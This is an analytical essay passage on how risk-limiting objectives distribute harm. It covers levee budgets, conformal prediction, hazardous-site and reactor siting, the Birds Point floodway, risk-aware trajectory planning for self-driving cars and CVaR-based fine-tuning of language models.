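The aircraft could cross a boundary at any step of the flight, so planners use Boole's inequality to give each step its own share of ε. Earlier methods gave every step an equal share, which wastes permitted risk where the aircraft is far from any hazard and forces a long detour where it has to pass close to one. Ono and colleagues let the software choose the shares along with the route.

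Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, show how a share turns into a safety margin. If position errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, a step with permitted failure probability d needs a planned distance from the boundary of at least:

s · Φ⁻¹(1 − d)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A share of 0.01 requires a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, and a share of 0.04 requires 1.75. Barbosa and Löfberg also let the software revise the division during operation, because the best division may change as the vehicle moves.

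The same passengers are on board throughout the flight, so the timing of the risk doesn't matter to them. But when each limit protects different people, the same optimisation moves risk from one person to another.

### Two levees

In the town example from earlier, one levee protects the 950 city residents and another protects the 50 villagers. Lowering group i's failure probability to d_i costs a_i · ln(1/d_i), so each halving costs 0.69a_i. Suppose a is 1 for the city and 4 for the village, perhaps because the village needs a long levee on soft ground. The planner wants the cheapest plan in which the two failure probabilities add up to 0.05.

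A small increase in d_i saves a_i/d_i per unit of probability. At the optimum this saving must be the same for both levees, or the planner could save money by moving some of the permitted risk from one to the other. So d_i is proportional to a_i:

d_i = 0.05 · a_i / (a_1 + a_2)

The city's levee may fail with probability 0.01 and the village's with probability 0.04, at a total cost of ln 100 + 4 ln 25, or about 17.5. An equal split of 0.025 each would cost about 18.4, so the planner saves about 5 per cent by leaving the village with four times the city's risk.

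This supports the part of the third premise about people who are expensive to protect, but not the idea that small groups do worse, because the calculation doesn't include the number of people. If the city's levee were the more expensive one, the city would get the larger share of the risk.

A planner who minimises expected harm would treat the village worse. With the same budget of 17.5, that planner sets d_i in proportion to a_i divided by the number of people behind the levee, which leaves the village with a failure probability of 0.072.

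| Rule | City levee fails | Village levee fails | Expected number harmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probabilities sum to 0.05, cheapest split | 0.01 | 0.04 | 11.5 | 17.5 |
| Failure probabilities sum to 0.05, equal split | 0.025 | 0.025 | 25 | 18.4 |
| Lowest expected harm on a budget of 17.5 | 0.0009 | 0.072 | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| More than 100 people harmed with probability at most 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 97.5 | 3.0 |

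In the last row, the planner applies a chance constraint to total harm instead of to each levee. Only a failure of the city's levee can harm more than 100 people, so the cheapest plan spends nothing on the village. The same can happen to any group smaller than the threshold if its losses never coincide with enough others to cross it. A chance constraint can therefore protect a small group better or worse than minimising the average would, depending on what the designer counts as a failure.

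The unequal split also depends on adding the two failure probabilities, as in Boole's inequality. Suppose a single river threatens both levees, and the stronger one fails only in floods that also break the weaker one. The probability that at least one fails is then the larger of the two probabilities. The cheapest way to keep it at 0.05 is to give both levees a failure probability of 0.05, which costs about 15. The risks are then equal, but both are higher than before. Planners often don't know enough about how the failures overlap to do this, so they use the sum.

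Some engineers prefer several joint constraints, each with its own permitted risk level. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Joint Chance Constraints Approximation for Uncertainty Modeling in Dispatch Problems*, consider a power grid that draws on pools of electric cars and home heating systems. If one constraint covers the whole grid and one pool is very unpredictable, the operator may have to accept a higher risk everywhere to find a workable plan. Wen and colleagues would instead set each pool's risk level separately, based partly on how far it has deviated from past instructions.

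Separate constraints for each pool prevent an unpredictable pool from lowering the standard for the rest, but they can also give the unpredictable pool a looser limit. For levees, they would protect the city from the village's high costs. They can protect a small group only if someone sets that group's limit with its safety in mind.

### Predictions that are right for 95 per cent of people

A forecaster who promises to be right 95 per cent of the time faces a similar choice about which cases to get wrong. Conformal prediction turns a model's single forecast into a range with a guaranteed success rate. The forecaster takes n past cases that the model did not train on and ranks the sizes of its errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted error rate ε, the margin is the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number. With 99 cases and ε = 0.05, it is the 95th smallest error.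 The range is the forecast plus or minus this margin.

If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 errors, so the range misses the true value with probability at most ε. This holds however poor the model is. Statisticians call it marginal coverage. With X for what the forecaster knows about a person, Y for the true outcome and C(X) for the range, it says:

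P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − ε

Conditional coverage is the stronger promise that the range succeeds at this rate for people of every description x:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − ε for every x

Suppose a model predicts how deep floodwater will be at each house, and its errors are at most 10 centimetres in the city and at least 50 in the village. A margin of 10 centimetres covers the true depth for all 950 city residents and none of the 50 villagers, or exactly 95 per cent of people. As with the service target, the rule allows the forecaster to be wrong for everyone in a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population, and the ranges are narrowest when that group is the one hardest to predict.

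No method can guarantee exact conditional coverage without further assumptions. Vladimir Vovk proved a version of this in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved another in 2014. When X includes something continuous, such as exact location, a method that guarantees this coverage for every possible distribution of data must give ranges of infinite average width at almost every value of X. This is because a finite sample will almost certainly contain nobody from a small enough area around a given house. The data would look the same whether floods there were ordinary or ten times as deep, so a safe range has to include both depths and, by the same argument, any greater depth.

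A weaker promise is to cover every group that makes up at least some share δ of the population, without naming the groups. A forecaster can keep it by requiring marginal coverage of 1 − εδ, because a group of share δ with an error rate above ε would push the overall error rate above εδ. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the forecaster needs 99.75 per cent coverage overall. For normally distributed errors, this widens everyone's margin from 1.96 to 3.02 standard deviations, or by 54 per cent. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2021 that no method can do much better while protecting every group of that size under every distribution.

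Protecting named groups is easier. The forecaster can calculate one margin from city cases and another from village cases, which guarantees 95 per cent coverage in each group. The village needs at least 19 past cases, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of errors available. Coverage also varies more when the sample is small. If the errors vary continuously, the coverage villagers get from a margin based on 99 cases has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points around 95 per cent, compared with about 0.5 points for 1,999 cases. When villagers are 5 per cent of the population, a random sample needs about 2,000 people to include 99 of them. Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès have since extended the guarantee to groups that overlap, such as villagers and people over 70, but someone still has to list the groups.

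Equal coverage also doesn't make the forecasts equally useful. Both groups may get ranges that are right 95 per cent of the time, but with a margin of 10 centimetres in the city and 60 in the village. If the forecast is one metre, a city resident knows what to move upstairs, while a villager may not know whether to leave the house. The villager would gain more from a better model of the low ground than from a wider margin.

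## Who bears the harm: evidence from hazardous sites and flood diversion

The village in the flood example is small and costly to protect, but the example leaves open who lives there. The argument's fourth premise is that concentrated harm falls disproportionately on members of small, poor or poorly measured groups.

For more than forty years, American researchers have studied who lives beside hazardous waste. The firms that choose those sites do not minimise CVaR, so the studies can only show who is easy to burden. Evidence about tail objectives has to come from cases where planners tried to limit a worst case, such as nuclear reactors and a floodway on the Mississippi.

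### The neighbourhoods before the facilities arrived

Mohai and Saha (2015), in *Which came first, people or pollution?*, identified 413 commercial facilities that were legally treating, storing or disposing of hazardous waste in 1999. They kept the 319 that opened between 1966 and 1995, because earlier opening dates were unreliable. They drew a circle with a radius of 3 kilometres around each facility and used the census nearest to its opening date to estimate who lived inside. When a circle covered only part of a census tract, a small area for which the government publishes figures, they counted the same share of the tract's residents.

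They sorted the facilities into six groups by opening date. In every group, people of colour made up a larger share of the population inside the circles than outside them at about the time the facilities opened. The neighbourhoods were also poorer.

A separate regression tested whether race mattered after accounting for land values. It used each tract's ethnic make-up, mean property value, education and occupations to predict whether at least half the tract's area would lie within 3 kilometres of a new facility. The table converts the coefficients into the change in the odds of a nearby facility when a group's share of residents is ten percentage points higher and everything else is equal. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

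| Facilities opened | Number | Black share | Hispanic share | Asian or Pacific Islander share | Did low property values predict a facility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 26 | −13% | +12% | – | No |
| 1971–75 | 55 | −5% | (+3%) | – | No |
| 1976–80 | 88 | +8% | +20% | +35% | No |
| 1981–85 | 68 | +21% | +22% | (+21%) | Yes |
| 1986–90 | 58 | (+3%) | +18% | +43% | Yes |
| 1991–95 | 24 | (−3%) | (−28%) | +45% | Yes |

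Mohai and Saha conclude that race predicted the location of new facilities independently of property values, and more strongly than the other characteristics did. This conclusion fits the years from 1976 to 1990 well, but the other years less well. A higher Black share of the population significantly raised the odds of a new facility in only two of the six periods and lowered them in the first two, while low property values predicted a facility in all three periods after 1980.

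### Why census tracts hid the pattern

Two national studies in the 1990s had found much less, as Mohai and Saha (2015) describe in a companion review. John Michael Oakes and colleagues compared tracts that had facilities with other industrial tracts and found no sign that firms systematically chose minority or poor areas. Vicki Been and Francis Gupta found that the share of Black residents in a tract did not affect its chance of getting a facility, and that poorer tracts were less likely to get one.

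Both studies compared whole tracts that contained a facility with those that didn't, a method called unit-hazard coincidence. Mohai and Saha (2007), in *Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste*, tested how much the choice of method matters. They used the same 608 facilities as Been and the same 1990 census, so only the method differed.

| Population in 1990 | People of colour | Below the poverty line |
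|---|---|---|
| Tracts that contain a facility | 25.4% | 13.6% |
| All other tracts | 24.2% | 13.1% |
| Tracts mostly within 1 mile of a facility | 46.2% | 20.6% |
| Tracts mostly farther away | 24.0% | 13.0% |

The gap in ethnic make-up is 1.2 percentage points under the older method and 22.2 under the newer one. One reason is that 49 per cent of the facilities stand within a quarter of a mile of their tract's boundary, and the older method puts people just across that boundary in the comparison group even though they live next to the waste. The other reason is that tracts with a facility range from less than a tenth of a square mile to more than 7,500 square miles, so the older method can also count people who live dozens of miles away as neighbours.

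Comparing whole tracts could also exaggerate a disparity. Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins (2018), in *Environmental Justice*, a review of the economics, point out that officials draw tracts to contain similar people, so a concentration of one group right beside a facility can affect the figures for a much wider area. In practice, though, such comparisons seem mostly to understate disparities. Banzhaf and colleagues cite a survey of 110 studies in which most of those that found no correlation had used large geographical units.

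This is directly relevant to the phrase "poorly measured" in the fourth premise. A planner with only tract averages would see almost no difference between people who live near a facility and people who don't, and would have no reason to correct for it.

The pattern varies by type of hazard. Public Health Post's *Superfund Divide* describes research on the contaminated sites that the federal government lists for clean-up. People living within three miles of these sites closely resemble the US population as a whole. Near the most hazardous types, such as those contaminated with metals or industrial chemicals, residents are more likely to be poor and to belong to minorities.

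### Discrimination, weak opposition and cheap land

Researchers have offered three main reasons why a firm would choose a poor or minority neighbourhood in the first place.

Deliberate racial hostility is the simplest explanation, but Banzhaf and colleagues call it a red herring because few activists claim that it explains the pattern. Discrimination can also be indirect. In the early and middle twentieth century, American cities often zoned industry into minority districts, and lenders refused minority families loans in white ones. A firm looking for industrially zoned land today will find much of it in those minority districts, even if the firm ignores who lives there. Mohai and Saha call this side-effect discrimination. The estimates for 1976 to 1990 are the best national evidence that something connected with race matters beyond property values, but a regression on census data can't identify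 what it is.

The second explanation is that firms go where they expect the least opposition. Cain, Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues, in *Recent Findings and Methodologies in Economics Research in Environmental Justice*, cite work by James Hamilton, who found that firms were less likely to expand hazardous waste processing in communities better able to organise politically. They also cite a more recent study of waste disposal, in which local bans demanded by residents could shift waste from facilities near white residents to facilities near Hispanic residents.

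Historical evidence also gives this explanation some support. In Michigan, Saha and Mohai found no racial disparity in siting before 1970. A disparity emerged in the 1970s and grew in the 1980s, by which time richer communities had learned from toxic disasters such as Love Canal to fight new facilities. In the national data, tracts with more professionals and managers were less likely to get a facility in four of the six periods. Mohai and Saha read this as a sign of political influence, but it could equally be because professionals live far from industrial land.

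Economists have tended to favour the third explanation, cost. Ann Wolverton modelled the firm's choice of location using conditions at the time of siting, and found that land, labour and transport explained the pattern better than the residents' race or income did. Banzhaf and colleagues treat this as important evidence, but she studied large industrial polluters, not commercial waste facilities. In earlier work on waste facilities, manufacturing employment was the strongest predictor of location, which also fits the cost explanation.

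The three explanations are hard to separate because each can cause the others. Past discrimination lowers land values, and low land values attract industry, which leaves the remaining residents with fewer allies when the next proposal comes. In the version of their review published a year later, Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins (2019) still called for more research on how much each mechanism matters. But the distinction makes little difference to a planner who minimises cost, because cheap land and weak opposition both make a site less expensive, whatever produced them.

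### People who move in afterwards

Poor households can also move near a facility after it opens, which economists call "coming to the nuisance". Pollution lowers house prices, richer households pay to leave, and poorer ones accept the pollution because they need the money for other things.

Mohai and Saha tracked the populations of neighbourhoods around hazardous waste facilities up to the 2000 census. Around most groups of facilities, white residents left, Hispanic and Asian residents arrived, and the number of Black residents changed little. But where the data went back far enough, these changes had begun a decade or two before the facility opened. Mohai and Saha infer that neighbourhoods in transition attract facilities, perhaps because new residents have fewer local organisations to help them resist. An earlier study of Los Angeles reached the same conclusion.

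Thirty years may be too short to see the full effect. Clay, Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Lifecycle Impacts of Power Plant Siting*, assembled records of American fossil-fuel power plants from 1900 to 2020. They found that companies built where there were customers, factories and coal, and found little evidence that companies had favoured counties with larger Black populations. Yet thirty years after a county's first plant opened, the Black share of its population was just over one percentage point higher than it would otherwise have been. After fifty to seventy years, it was four points higher.

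Counties that got their first plant between 1900 and 1949 account for the whole effect. Those decades overlap with the Great Migration, when millions of Black Americans moved from the South to northern cities while many white residents left for the suburbs, so pollution is probably only part of the cause. Because Clay and colleagues measured whole counties, they missed moves between neighbourhoods, and they suggest that their figures understate the full change.

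Discrimination can also limit people's choice of where to move. Cain and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers sent rental inquiries under different names. Landlords in places with little pollution were less likely to reply to inquiries under Black or Hispanic names than to those under white names.

The result on power plants makes the fourth premise harder to apply, because the people represented in the columns of the harm table can change. A site may burden no particular group when it opens but have a poor minority living beside it fifty years later, with the same risk to each resident.

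### A landfill in Warren County

In 1978 a contractor illegally dumped 31,000 gallons of toxic PCBs along 210 miles of road in North Carolina, and the state needed somewhere to bury the contaminated soil. As Banzhaf and colleagues recount, the site had to be isolated from highly populated areas, which would limit the number of people a leak could reach. That left two candidates. One was a public landfill in Chatham County, where 27 per cent of residents were Black and 6 per cent of families were poor. The other was a foreclosed property in Warren County, where 60 per cent of residents were Black and 25 per cent of families were poor.

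The state chose Warren County, although the water table there was shallow and neighbours drank from private wells. Officials had invited Chatham's residents to take part in the decision because the land there was public, but they did not invite Warren's residents. The nearest community, Shocco, had no mayor or council. Protests in 1982 helped start the environmental justice movement. After evidence of a leak emerged in 1993, contractors dug up and burned the soil at a cost of $18 million.

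The isolation rule resembles a limit on the worst case. It ensured that the landfill would go to a small community but did not determine which one, because both counties met it. The choice between them depended on who owned the land and who had a say. In the town example, the tail objective likewise left open the choice between a fixed village and a lottery among districts.

Apart from that one criterion, these siting decisions show no sign of a tail objective. A firm that compares land prices and likely opposition is not listing possible disasters or trying to limit their total harm. Its choices are still evidence about the prices a tail-averse planner would face, and those prices often shift harm towards poor and minority neighbourhoods.

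### Reactors and population density

Reactor siting comes closer to a worst-case objective. In 1962, American regulators adopted siting criteria under which applicants were to assume a major accident, generally one that melts a substantial part of the core, and work out the effects on people nearby. As with any worst-case rule, applicants did not have to estimate how likely the accident was.

Reactor siting rules favor areas of low population density, much as rules for routing dangerous cargo favor routes that avoid cities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance has long recommended sites where the average population density within any radius up to 20 miles is at most 500 people per square mile. This limits the number of people a severe release could reach. The limit is fairly generous, allowing about 1,600 people within a mile of the reactor and about 630,000 within 20 miles. It would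 still exclude a site like Ravenswood in Queens, where the utility Consolidated Edison applied in 1962 to build a reactor in the middle of New York City before withdrawing its application in 1964.

The people who live near the plant bear the risk, and a density rule makes them mostly rural or small-town residents. In the United States, rural areas are on average whiter than cities, though often poorer, so there is no general reason to expect these residents to belong to an ethnic minority. Exceptions include the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota, which is next to the reservation of the Prairie Island Indian Community, and the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which is in a county where nearly half the residents are Black.

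People living near a nuclear plant usually receive no personal payment for the risk. Their local governments often collect substantial property taxes from the plant, and under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, insurers and the industry pay for damage after an accident. At Prairie Island, the plant's owner also makes yearly payments to the tribe.

Reactor siting, however, is a seriously flawed test of tail objectives. Suppose the same reactor, with the same chance of an accident, could go beside 600,000 people or beside 20,000. The second site lowers the worst total and the average by the same proportion, so a planner who minimised expected harm would choose it too. People near the second site also face no higher individual risk than people at the same distance from the first would have faced, whereas plan B raised the villagers' risk. Grouping reactors together would concentrate risk as plan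 B did. If a utility put four reactors at one remote site instead of one near each of four towns, the remote site's neighbours would face roughly four times the risk of living near a single reactor.

Britain's experience suggests that regulators considered more than the worst case. The first commercial nuclear stations were built mostly on thinly populated coasts and estuaries. In 1968 the government relaxed this siting policy for a newer design with a concrete pressure vessel, and stations followed near Hartlepool and Heysham. A pure worst-case rule gives no credit for making an accident less likely. The American criteria also limit the radiation dose that any one person near the site could receive in the assumed accident, so they restrict the columns of the harm table as well as the rows.

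### The Birds Point–New Madrid floodway

On the Mississippi, planners deliberately moved harm from one group to another. After the great flood of 1927, the US Army Corps of Engineers designed a system of levees and floodways for the lower river. According to the Truthdig article *How the Army Corps' Hesitation Nearly Destroyed a City*, engineers meant the system to withstand the worst probable floods, and it needed the extra capacity of four floodways to do so.

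One of these is a stretch of Missouri farmland between Birds Point and New Madrid, across the river from the city of Cairo, Illinois. The head of the Corps thought a floodway there would be cheaper and less dangerous than building higher and stronger levees, which would have spared the farmland. Congress authorised the floodway in 1928, and the Corps first flooded it in 1937.

The second time was in 2011. The river at Cairo had reached a record 61.1 feet, and on 2 May forecasters predicted it would reach 63. That night the Corps blew up a section of the levee, flooding 130,000 acres. USGS's *New Madrid Floodway before and after breach* records that the river near Cairo fell by nearly half a foot in the first hour. Larry Larson, who led an association of floodplain managers, told PBS that the breach was "sacrificing a few to save a lot". The Southeast Missourian reported that the Corps later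 maintained the breach had saved billions of dollars in damage.

The harm fell on a very small group. AgWeb's *Birds Point Levee* reports roughly 60 farming families in the floodway, and an opinion piece in the Southeast Missourian says the water destroyed 100 homes. That is about one home for every two square miles. By comparison, the Corps was protecting Cairo, which had 2,800 people, and other towns along the rivers.

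ProPublica's *How the Army Corps’ Hesitation Nearly Destroyed a City* describes Cairo, which the Corps protected, as impoverished and majority-Black. If the fourth premise were a reliable guide, the people in the floodway should have been poorer or more often members of a minority than those the Corps protected. The floodway's landowners also had some influence. R. D. James, a member of the commission that advised on the decision, told Defense Media Network that his family's land lay in the floodway.

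The floodway is better evidence of a tail-risk-averse objective than the reactors are, mainly because of the decision made in 1928. Planners committed a particular piece of land to flood whenever the river rose high enough, which reduced total damage in the worst case and settled in advance who would bear the harm. The opening of the floodway in 2011 is weaker evidence. By the night of 2 May there was little uncertainty left about the river, so a planner minimising expected damage would probably have opened it too, if the Corps's estimate of the savings is even roughly right.

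ProPublica mainly criticises the Corps for waiting several critical days to act, a delay it says caused millions of dollars in avoidable damage. By that account, officials were more reluctant to flood the small group than either objective would justify. An automated planner that minimised total damage would not hold back in this way unless its designers programmed it to.

### What the people in the floodway were paid

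The government had bought easements, which are rights to flood the land, when it created the floodway. These rights stay with the deeds, so a later owner could lose a crop or a house without a new payment. That owner may have paid less for the land, but only if the price reflected the flood risk.

The day after the first breach, 25 farmers sued for compensation. They said they had never signed the easements and that the Corps lacked rights over the land, but experts told St. Louis Public Radio (2011) that the deeds did allow the flooding. Farmers had also sued after 1937, and the courts sided with the Corps. In the 1990s, the Corps considered buying all the land in the floodway and leasing it back to the residents at their own risk, but did not go ahead.

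The people who fared worst may have been the residents of Pinhook, a village inside the floodway. St. Louis Public Radio traces it to African-American farmers who bought land there before the Second World War. This minority community may have moved to land that was already burdened, although BlackPast's *Pinhook, Missouri (1927-2011)* (2018) dates the village to the year before Congress authorised the floodway. By 2011 only a few dozen people lived there. The journalist Janese Silvey put the number at about 40, mostly Black women, and reported that they had received nothing for their ruined homes and farmland.

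The families told the Southeast Missourian that they had federal flood insurance but it never paid, because the flood was deliberate and so not "an act of God". They applied for a federal buyout in February 2012, and contractors had demolished almost all the habitable buildings by the end of 2015. In January 2018, almost seven years after the flood, the state awarded the community $450,000 towards land and construction elsewhere. A Mennonite charity built nine new houses that year, according to the community's own site, Rebuild Pinhook. These facts don't settle the moral question of whether any payment could make up for the loss of the village.

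Pinhook shows how much the answer depends on the size of the area examined, as with the census tracts. At the scale of the whole floodway, the Corps flooded sparsely populated farmland to save Cairo, a poor, mostly Black city, but inside the floodway a small Black community lost every home and waited years for help.

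## Self-driving cars and language models trained to avoid rare harms

Researchers can change a software system's objective, leave everything else alone and count who comes off worse, which they can't do with the 1928 Mississippi floodway. The studies below don't directly measure whether a tail objective concentrates harm, but they give clues about where it might. The driving studies report who bears the risk, but they compare cars programmed to put their own occupants first with cars programmed to consider other road users too, rather than comparing average-harm and tail-harm objectives. The language-model studies use CVaR, but they give their main results by test set rather than by group of user.

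### How a car's path divides risk

Suppose a self-driving car is overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Passing close puts the cyclist at risk. Moving towards the centre line shifts some of that risk to the car's own passengers and the oncoming driver.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that weighs these risks explicitly. For each possible path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the resulting harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends heavily on how abruptly a collision changes someone's speed. If A and B collide at speeds v_A and v_B and at an angle θ, the change for A is:

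Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos θ)

Here m_A and m_B are their masses. A 1,500-kilogram car that hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian therefore changes the pedestrian's speed about 19 times as much as its own. The planner ignores age and sex.

It then scores each path on several terms:

- **Lowest total risk:** the average risk of all road users.
- **Equal risk:** the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
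- **Protection of the worst-off:** the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on this path, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1 to shrink it.
- **Responsibility:** a discount on the risk of people who create danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules.

There is also a maximum acceptable risk. The car may take a path that exceeds it only if no other path is available.

These terms can pull in different directions. In the next table, the numbers are invented and risks are in millionths.

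| | Pass close to the cyclist | Pass near the centre line |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car's passengers | 1 | 4 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 8 | 3 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 1 | 4 |
| Average risk | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Average difference between pairs | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A selfish car and a car that minimises average risk both pass close to the cyclist. The equal-risk term favours the centre line, and a maximum acceptable risk of 5 would rule out the close pass. But the term meant to protect the worst-off favours the close pass, because a head-on crash would do more harm than a glancing blow to the cyclist, and this term ignores how unlikely the crash is. If the planner adds up the first three terms with equal weights, the car passes close to the cyclist at γ = 100 and near the centre line at γ = 150. So a worst-case term can move risk onto a vulnerable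 person, depending on the value of γ.

### Simulated results by type of road user

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic situations, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner that ignored risk. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car, and gave the remaining terms equal weight.

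Among the 100 highest risks for each type of road user, both risk-aware planners produced lower risks for everyone than the standard planner. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner left the car's own risk about the same and greatly reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than the car's occupants, because a collision hurts them more.

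The simulated crashes gave weaker support. Total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of crashes and partly to errors in the risk model. They also switched on all the terms together, so the results don't show the effect of the worst-off term alone.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (February 2026). Their car minimised its own risk, the risk to other road users, or the average of the two, while trying to keep to its route and speed. They simulated 683 situations, 547 at T-junctions and the rest involving merging or motorway driving.

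Switching from minimising the car's own risk to minimising the average of its risk and other road users' risk lowered the risk to each of the other road users by between 8.4 and 22.3 per cent and raised the car's own risk by between 7.5 and 8.7 per cent. The size of the change depended on how well others could predict the car's movements. In one T-junction example, the car minimising only its own risk turned in front of approaching traffic, whereas the car minimising the average waited. Minimising only other people's risk produced the highest total risk of the three objectives, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer.

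Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the 2022 planner for treating risk as the same from everyone's point of view. The criticism is fair about perception, since a driver may not have noticed a car in their blind spot. It seems less fair about severity, because the 2022 harm formula already gives a pedestrian and a car different values. The newer results combine all other road users into one group, so they don't show whether cyclists gained more or less than drivers.

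Both studies measure risk per encounter, but concentrated harm builds up over many encounters. A cyclist overtaken by 50 self-driving cars on each of 250 working days is overtaken 12,500 times a year. A small bias in how cars pass cyclists could add up to a large risk for a regular commuter, even though each pass looks safe.

Neither study minimises the CVaR of total harm. A planner that did might neglect lone cyclists for a different reason. A collision with one cyclist usually injures one person, while a pile-up or a bus crash can injure dozens. If the larger crashes fill the worst 1 per cent of cases, harm to the cyclist adds nothing to CVaR, just as the village's floods added nothing once the chemical works filled the tail.

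### How CVaR enters the training of a language model

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A separate reward model scores the language model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ordinary RLHF maximises the average score, so high scores for many pleasant responses can offset low scores for a few vicious ones.

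Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, replaced the average with CVaR in a method that they first presented in 2024. It works as follows:

1. Train the model on examples of acceptable text.
2. Draw a batch of prompts and have the model write a response to each.
3. Score the responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.
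4. Discard the high-scoring responses and keep the lowest-scoring share.
5. Update the model using only the responses that remain.
6. Repeat with new prompts.

In the early rounds the method skips the fourth step, so that the model also learns from its successes. Then the share it keeps shrinks gradually. With 100 responses per batch and a tail share of 20 per cent, training starts with all 100 and ends with the worst 20. (Chaudhary and colleagues write α for the tail share, which is 1 − α in the convention used here.)

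In the tests, the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity. The table gives average scores for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the most difficult prompts. Higher scores are better, but each column has its own scale.

| Training | Film reviews | Jigsaw comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
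| Acceptable examples only | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| CVaR version | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

Chaudhary and colleagues report that the CVaR version also did better than ordinary RLHF over all prompts, so average performance did not obviously suffer. The model became slightly worse at predicting positive reviews, though. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

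A model can also score better by contradicting the person who wrote the prompt. When one prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, the CVaR-trained model continued by saying that it "was fantastic and I loved". This counts as success on the test, but a writing assistant trained the same way would be less useful to people writing complaints than to people writing compliments.

### Constraining the whole range of outcomes

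Another approach, Safe RLHF, uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, which it calls cost. It maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replaced the limit on the average in March 2026 with a constraint based on stochastic dominance. One model's costs dominate another's if they are at least as high at every quantile. Write Q_old(q) and Q_new(q) for the quantiles of cost before and after training. The new model must satisfy:

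∫ w(q) · max(Q_old(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

Here κ is the required improvement and w(q) is the weight on each quantile. Equal weights count all quantiles equally, while putting all the weight on quantiles above α gives a CVaR version. The maximum counts improvements but doesn't subtract worsening, so the constraint guarantees a lower CVaR only if costs don't rise elsewhere in the tail.

Chittepu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, using the BeaverTails collection of risky prompts. The cost model classified 55 per cent of responses as safe before this training, 93 per cent after Safe RLHF and 97 per cent after the CVaR version. The CVaR version had much lower tail costs than Safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher and its responses scored lower for helpfulness.

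This is the clearest example among these methods of the tail improving while the average got worse. The share of safe responses went up, so the worse average doesn't necessarily mean that more people received harmful answers. Ordinary responses probably moved closer to the borderline while the worst ones improved. The version weighted towards a single quantile, as VaR is, did poorly, with only 88 per cent of its responses safe and wide variation between training runs.

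Another language model compared pairs of responses to HarmBench, a separate set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. It rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6 per cent of cases and more harmful in 24.9 per cent, with the rest tied. The CVaR version's advantage is small given the variation between runs.

### Training on the worst 10 per cent or the worst 90 per cent

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (September 2026), Liu, Wu and colleagues trained a single model that takes the tail share as an input, so that a user can choose how cautious it should be. They used Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with a small network that predicts the threshold c for each prompt. On tail shares left out of training, the model's results were close to those of models trained separately for each share.

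Their baselines are more useful here. They trained several versions of Pythia-70M, a very small model, with Chaudhary and colleagues' method, changing only the tail share. They measured each version's average score over its worst 20 per cent of responses and over its worst 80 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is fairly close to an ordinary average.

| Test | Trained on the worst 10%: worst 20%, worst 80% | Trained on the worst 90%: worst 20%, worst 80% |
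|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 8.48, 9.14 | 5.57, 8.74 |
| Film reviews | 0.66, 0.79 | 0.29, 0.89 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | −0.105, −0.086 | −0.292, −0.094 |

Higher scores are better on every measure. Concentrating on the worst 10 per cent improved both measures for harmful requests and toxicity. Only the film reviews show a trade-off, and there the gap of 0.10 on the broader measure is smaller than the variation between training runs (about 0.25).

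The argument's second premise depends on such a trade-off, and the evidence for one in language models is mixed. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) say in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that methods aimed at rare bad outputs typically lower average performance somewhat. Part of the reason may be inefficient training. As a model improves, it produces fewer bad responses to learn from, so Zhao and colleagues trained a second model to seek them out. In a toy test with one prompt and answers two tokens (word fragments) long, this method greatly reduced the probability of swear words with almost no change in the average score. With models of up to about a billion parameters, the method improved the trade-off but didn't remove it.

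### Responses, prompts and users

None of these methods takes the tail over users, and they differ in how they combine prompts and responses.

| Method | Where the worst cases come from |
|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | The lowest-scoring responses in a batch of different prompts |
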